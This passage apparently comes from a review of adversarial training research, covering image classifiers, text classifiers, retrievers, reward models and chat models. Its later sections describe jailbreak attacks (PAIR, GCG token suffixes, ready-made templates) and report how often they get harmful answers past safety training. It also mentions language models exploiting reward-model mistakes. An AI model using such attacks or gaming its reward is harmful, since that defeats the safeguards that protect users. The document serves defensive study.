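Ensemble adversarial training, which uses examples transferred from other networks, protected against transfer attacks from unfamiliar networks. A larger network trained this way came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences, where all the attacks were transfer attacks. But the training brought no improvement against stronger white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report error rates similar to those of the network trained only on its own single-step examples. An attack that took a random step and then a gradient step fooled that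 network 64.8% of the time.

They also prove that if a model resists the attacks used in training, its error against a future black-box attack is bounded, as long as the new attack is not much stronger on average. They did not test an attacker who uses the model's answers to adjust each alteration, and they acknowledge that such an attacker might do better.

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested this in *GenAttack*. The attack keeps a small group of altered copies of an image and scores each one by querying the model. It then keeps the best copy unchanged and replaces the others with new ones, made by mixing the pixel values of high-scoring pairs and adding random changes. For ImageNet, it searches for a coarse pattern of changes and enlarges it to cover the image.

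The test used targeted attacks on 100 photographs, with ε = 0.05 and up to a million queries each. The defended network was the version of Inception v3 trained with three other models.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 18%, median 2.6 million queries | 6%, median 3.6 million queries |
| GenAttack | 100%, median 11,081 queries | 95%, median 21,966 queries |

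Training on transferred examples roughly doubled the number of queries an attack needed and prevented only 5% of the attacks. At the 2024 prices given earlier, it would have raised the cost of a typical successful attack from at most $17 to at most $33. The attacks succeeded despite a smaller perturbation limit (ε = 0.05) than the 16/256 that Tramèr and colleagues used in their own tests. A developer who had tested only with ZOO would have thought the defence much stronger, because ZOO succeeded on only 6% of images.

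A more recent method had similar results, with better measurements. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on PGD examples built on four public models: one with ordinary training, two with adversarial training (one under an L∞ budget and one under an L2 budget), and one trained to withstand image corruption. They then tested the classifier against 264 transfer attacks, each pairing one of 24 public models with one of 11 attack methods. Only four of these attacks had supplied training examples. The classifier was 90.3% accurate under the most damaging of those four and 88.6% accurate under the most damaging of all 264.

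Variety among the source models mattered more than their number. Leaving out the model with L2 training lowered accuracy under the worst attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the one trained for robustness to corruption lowered it by 31.7. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy by only about one point. Transfer attacks from similar models tend to alter an image in similar directions, which may explain why a few sources were enough.

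The next table compares PubDef's accuracy with that of an undefended network and a white-box adversarially trained one.

| Training | Unaltered images | Worst of 264 transfer attacks | Square Attack, 100 queries | Square Attack, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.0% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| White-box adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 77.9% | 67.3% |

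PubDef resists transfer attacks better than white-box adversarial training does, and it loses almost no ordinary accuracy. Against Square Attack, it raises accuracy by 19 points when the attacker has 100 queries but by only 9 when the attacker has 1,000. PGD with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%, so essentially every test image still had an adversarial example close to it, even though the network did well against 260 attacks it was not trained on.

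Sitawarin and colleagues designed PubDef for services that keep their weights secret and use other defences against queries. When they added random noise to each input, PubDef's accuracy under 1,000 queries rose from 8.8% to 79.8%, slightly above the 78.9% for white-box adversarial training with the same noise. But noise alone raised the ordinary network's accuracy to 66.2%, so it accounted for most of the protection. These figures may be too favourable, since *Random Logit Scaling* reports that averaging several answers almost completely overcame a similar defence.

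### Weak examples at the start of training

Training on weak examples can be useful if stronger ones follow. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained a model on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, using a single-step attack for the first 20 and PGD for the rest. The final model was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. They suggest that very hard examples early in training may push a network towards needlessly complex features.

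To control the strength of the examples more precisely, they measured how much further the attack could still raise the loss:

c(x) = ε × (sum of the absolute values of g) − (x − x₀) · g

Here x₀ is the original image, x the altered one and g the gradient of the loss at x. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The first term is the largest rise in loss that a linear estimate allows within the budget, and the second is the part of that rise the current alteration already achieves.

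For example, if an image has two values, the gradient is (3, −1) and ε = 0.03, the dot product of the gradient and the alteration can be at most 0.03 × (3 + 1) = 0.12. An alteration of (0.03, 0.01) gives 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08, so c is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04. Changing the alteration to (0.03, −0.03) gives the full 0.12, so c is zero.

Training begins with a loose limit on c, so PGD can stop early with a weak example. The limit falls steadily to zero by epoch 100. The table compares this schedule with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The last column shows accuracy under a version of the white-box Carlini and Wagner attack.

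| Network and training | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer network, standard | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
| 8-layer network, weak examples first | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| WideResNet, standard | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet, weak examples first | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

The gains are two to three points under PGD and about one point or less under the stronger attack. A query attack could in principle supply the weak early examples, but Wang and colleagues did not try this. A developer who will need PGD later anyway can get weak examples from a single gradient step, which takes a tiny fraction of the computation of 1,000 queries.

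The measure c can also mislead, because it is zero whenever the gradient is zero. A model with masked gradients would therefore appear to have received the strongest possible examples.

### Text classifiers: TextFooler examples in training

Hauser and colleagues ran the query-based text attack TextFooler on the complete training sets for classifying news items and Yelp reviews. This produced 103,026 adversarial examples for news and 179,335 for Yelp. They then trained a new BERT classifier on the original and altered texts together, with each altered text keeping its original label.

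They compared this with two alternatives. One creates new adversarial examples throughout training, using a faster attack that can process many texts at once. The other uses no attack. It picks the most important words in each text, up to 40% of the total, and replaces them with random near-synonyms, favouring less similar ones. The table gives each attack's success rate on the trained classifiers. The stored examples came from TextFooler. PWWS and BERT-Attack are query attacks that were not used in training, and in this test they could use only substitutes with a word similarity above 0.5.

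| Texts and training | Unaltered accuracy | Training time | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, ordinary | 94.6% | 19 minutes | 85.0% | 16.4% | 20.7% |
| News, stored TextFooler examples | 94.3% | 45 hours | 56.2% | 12.5% | 17.4% |
| News, new examples during training | 92.8% | 160 hours | 34.5% | 6.5% | 9.4% |
| News, random substitutes | 94.8% | 5.6 hours | 52.4% | 10.7% | 18.6% |
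| Yelp, ordinary | 97.3% | 32 minutes | 90.5% | 33.3% | 49.5% |
| Yelp, stored TextFooler examples | 96.7% | 57 hours | 95.1% | 33.1% | 47.6% |
| Yelp, new examples during training | 95.9% | 108 hours | 59.5% | 14.6% | 25.5% |
| Yelp, random substitutes | 97.1% | 9.1 hours | 29.8% | 10.5% | 16.5% |

On news, training on TextFooler's output cut TextFooler's success rate by 29 percentage points. The success rates of the other two query attacks fell by three to four points each, but they had been much lower to begin with. On Yelp, after training on nearly 180,000 examples, TextFooler succeeded slightly more often than before, and the other attacks' success rates hardly changed. Hauser and colleagues did not test any white-box attack, so neither result shows whether the training would protect against attacks guided by gradients.

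They suspect that Yelp was too easy to attack. TextFooler stops at the first wrong label, so a model that is easy to fool produces examples with few changes. On Yelp, 26% of the examples differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% on news. On average, the attack replaced 16% of the words in a Yelp example and 24% in a news example. Training on such small changes does little to prepare a model for larger ones, and a new run of the attack can continue until it finds them.

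The results for random substitutes support this explanation. Training on random substitutes exposes the model to many more changed words per text, and on Yelp it cut TextFooler's success rate to 29.8% in less than a sixth of the time. On news, it did slightly better than training on stored TextFooler examples against TextFooler and PWWS, and slightly worse against BERT-Attack. Searching for the exact words that fooled an earlier model therefore added little benefit for the computation it took. Creating new examples during training worked best on news. It might have done better on Yelp with more training, but Hauser and colleagues stopped after five epochs because of the computation required.

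Training with random substitutes still helped when the attack had to stay closer to the original text. With TextFooler's sentence comparison corrected, this training reduced the attack's success rate from 49% to 14% on Yelp and from 25% to 16% on news. Many substitutions change a text's meaning, so some of the training texts probably had the wrong label, but accuracy on unaltered texts barely changed.

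Hauser and colleagues also added a step after training. The classifier makes eight copies of each incoming text, replaces 40% of the words in each with random near-synonyms, and adds up the scores. When the classifier was also trained with random substitutes, TextFooler's success rate fell below 5% on both tasks. However, TextFooler built its examples by querying the classifier without the added step, and the researchers applied the step only to the finished examples. A real attacker would query the whole system, which Hauser and colleagues leave to future work to test.

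### Altered words and inserted sentences

An attacker can also insert new words without changing the original ones. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested how well training against one kind of attack protects against the other. They studied three kinds of model that score text. A retriever searches a large collection for passages relevant to a query, a reranker puts the retrieved passages in order, and a reward model rates a language model's answers.

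Such models make it easy to define a successful attack without judging what a text means. An attack that edits an irrelevant passage succeeds if the passage reaches first place, and one that edits a bad answer succeeds if that answer outscores the good one. When Tamber and colleagues inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a good answer, they counted any rise in its score as a success.

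Three of the attacks edit the text step by step. One makes simple edits, such as swapping two letters or deleting a word. Another replaces words with suggestions from a model similar to BERT. These two need only the target model's scores, while the third, HotFlip, is a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose replacements. Each attack could test 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps.

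For the corresponding training, the researchers made a single edit or insertion to each text and added a penalty if the altered text outscored the original:

penalty = max(0, score of altered text − score of original)²

The penalty is 0.04 if an edit raises a score from 0.40 to 0.60, and zero if the edit lowers the score. The training examples were much weaker than the test attacks, which could combine hundreds of edits.

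The table gives the average number of steps each editing attack needed, counting a failure as 512 steps, and the success rate for inserted sentences. Higher step counts and lower success rates mean a more robust model. "Combined" training uses simple edits, HotFlip, insertions and a one-step version of PGD.

| Model and training | Simple edits | Suggested words | HotFlip (white-box) | Inserted sentence |
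|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, ordinary | 63 | 34 | 16 | 31.2% |
| Retriever, simple edits | 161 | 39 | 20 | 29.5% |
| Retriever, insertions | 64 | 34 | 16 | 10.2% |
| Retriever, combined | 163 | 44 | 24 | 10.4% |
| Reranker, ordinary | 122 | 88 | 62 | 21.1% |
| Reranker, simple edits | 270 | 115 | 106 | 23.0% |
| Reranker, insertions | 112 | 83 | 52 | 0.2% |
| Reranker, combined | 273 | 116 | 151 | 0.3% |
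| Reward model, ordinary | 98 | 49 | 94 | 2.3% |
| Reward model, simple edits | 256 | 71 | 176 | 1.8% |
| Reward model, insertions | 163 | 74 | 142 | 0.03% |
| Reward model, combined | 276 | 83 | 272 | 0.03% |

Training on simple edits more than doubled the number of steps the simple-edit attack needed on all three models. It helped less against the attack that uses suggested words, where the number of steps rose by 14% to 47%. It also made the white-box attack, HotFlip, harder, nearly doubling the steps it needed against the reward model. Training on weak examples made without gradients can therefore slow down a gradient attack. But it rarely stopped HotFlip, which still succeeded in 88% of attempts against the reward model, down from 95%, and in every attempt against the retriever.

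Protection mostly did not carry over between edits and insertions. A reranker trained on simple edits was slightly easier to fool with an inserted sentence than an ordinary reranker was, and one trained on insertions was slightly easier to fool with edits. Reward models were a partial exception, because training them on insertions increased the number of steps needed for all three editing attacks by about half or more, and helped more against these attacks than PGD training did. But training them on simple edits barely helped against insertions, cutting the success rate from 2.3% to 1.8%.

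Combined training gave the broadest protection and left the models' ordinary performance about the same or slightly better. This is the clearest example of the risk of training against a narrow attack. A developer who trained and tested a reranker only on edits would have seen good results and missed its weakness to insertions.

Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, and the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers. Tamber and colleagues also tested whether combined training helps with this problem, which none of the training had imitated. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary reward model and, separately, with one that had received combined training. When the combined training was of medium strength, a separate language model preferred the answers from the Llama trained with that reward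 model in about 46% of comparisons and those from the Llama trained with the ordinary one in 40% to 43%, with the rest tied. The difference is small but statistically significant. Llama also drifted less from its starting point when the reward model had received combined training.

### Language models and the strength of the training attack

Howe and colleagues also trained their language-model classifiers against the random-token query attack and, separately, against the white-box attack GCG. Both attacks add tokens to the end of a text. In each round of training, they attacked 200 texts using the current model, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered texts. The small batches kept the amount of computation manageable, and each round added examples made against the updated model.

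Training on random tokens gave only partial protection against GCG. For small models, GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that simple changes are enough to bring a model's failure rate down from near 100%, but that lowering it much further requires a kind of robustness that training on random tokens doesn't produce. Larger models, which GCG fooled less often to begin with, would then have less to gain from those simple changes.

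Training on GCG examples worked much better than training on random-token examples, which left most of GCG's success intact. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds of training, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The models also resisted BEAST, a weaker query attack, and a stronger version of GCG than the one used in training.

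Even training on a strong attack did not reliably protect models when the attack put its added tokens elsewhere in the text. When Howe and colleagues moved the tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection, but smaller ones lost much of it. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. The tokens had always come at the end during training, so the models may have learned to resist tokens there rather than strange tokens in general. The test with tokens at the beginning was run only once per model because it took a lot of computation.

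Howe and colleagues also tested whether developers can keep up with stronger attacks by doing more adversarial training. For each model size, they plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training, on logarithmic scales. The slope was always below 1, so doubling the training computation less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a developer would need four times as much training computation to double the attacker's. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

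Larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour. If that trend continued, attacks would eventually require more resources than defence, but this extrapolates far beyond the largest model tested, which had about 12 billion parameters.

Training a chatbot can make it more resistant to query attacks but less resistant to white-box ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, an open chat model, and a version with additional reinforcement learning for safety. They gave each attack ten attempts to get a harmful answer to each of 200 requests. In PAIR, a query attack, another language model reads the target's refusals and rewrites the request.

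| Attack | What the attacker uses | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | The target's answers | 98% | 75% |
| Ready-made templates | The target's answers | 86% | 83% |
| GCG | The target's gradients | 36% | 67% |

Extra general safety training lowered the success rate of PAIR, a query attack, by 23 percentage points but nearly doubled GCG's. A developer who tested only with query attacks would have concluded that the new version was safer. The training may not have targeted these attacks, so the comparison shows only that robustness to query attacks can improve while robustness to GCG gets worse.

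Ehghaghi and colleagues also followed an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, through its stages of training. The first stage, in which the model learned from example answers, cut the success rates of all three attacks from 100% to between 31% and 50%. Two later stages, which were not specifically about safety, raised all three rates to between 54% and 90%.

All these success rates come from standard attacks, which may be easier to resist than attacks adapted to the defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against 12 recent defences for language models, although attacks had almost never succeeded in the original tests.
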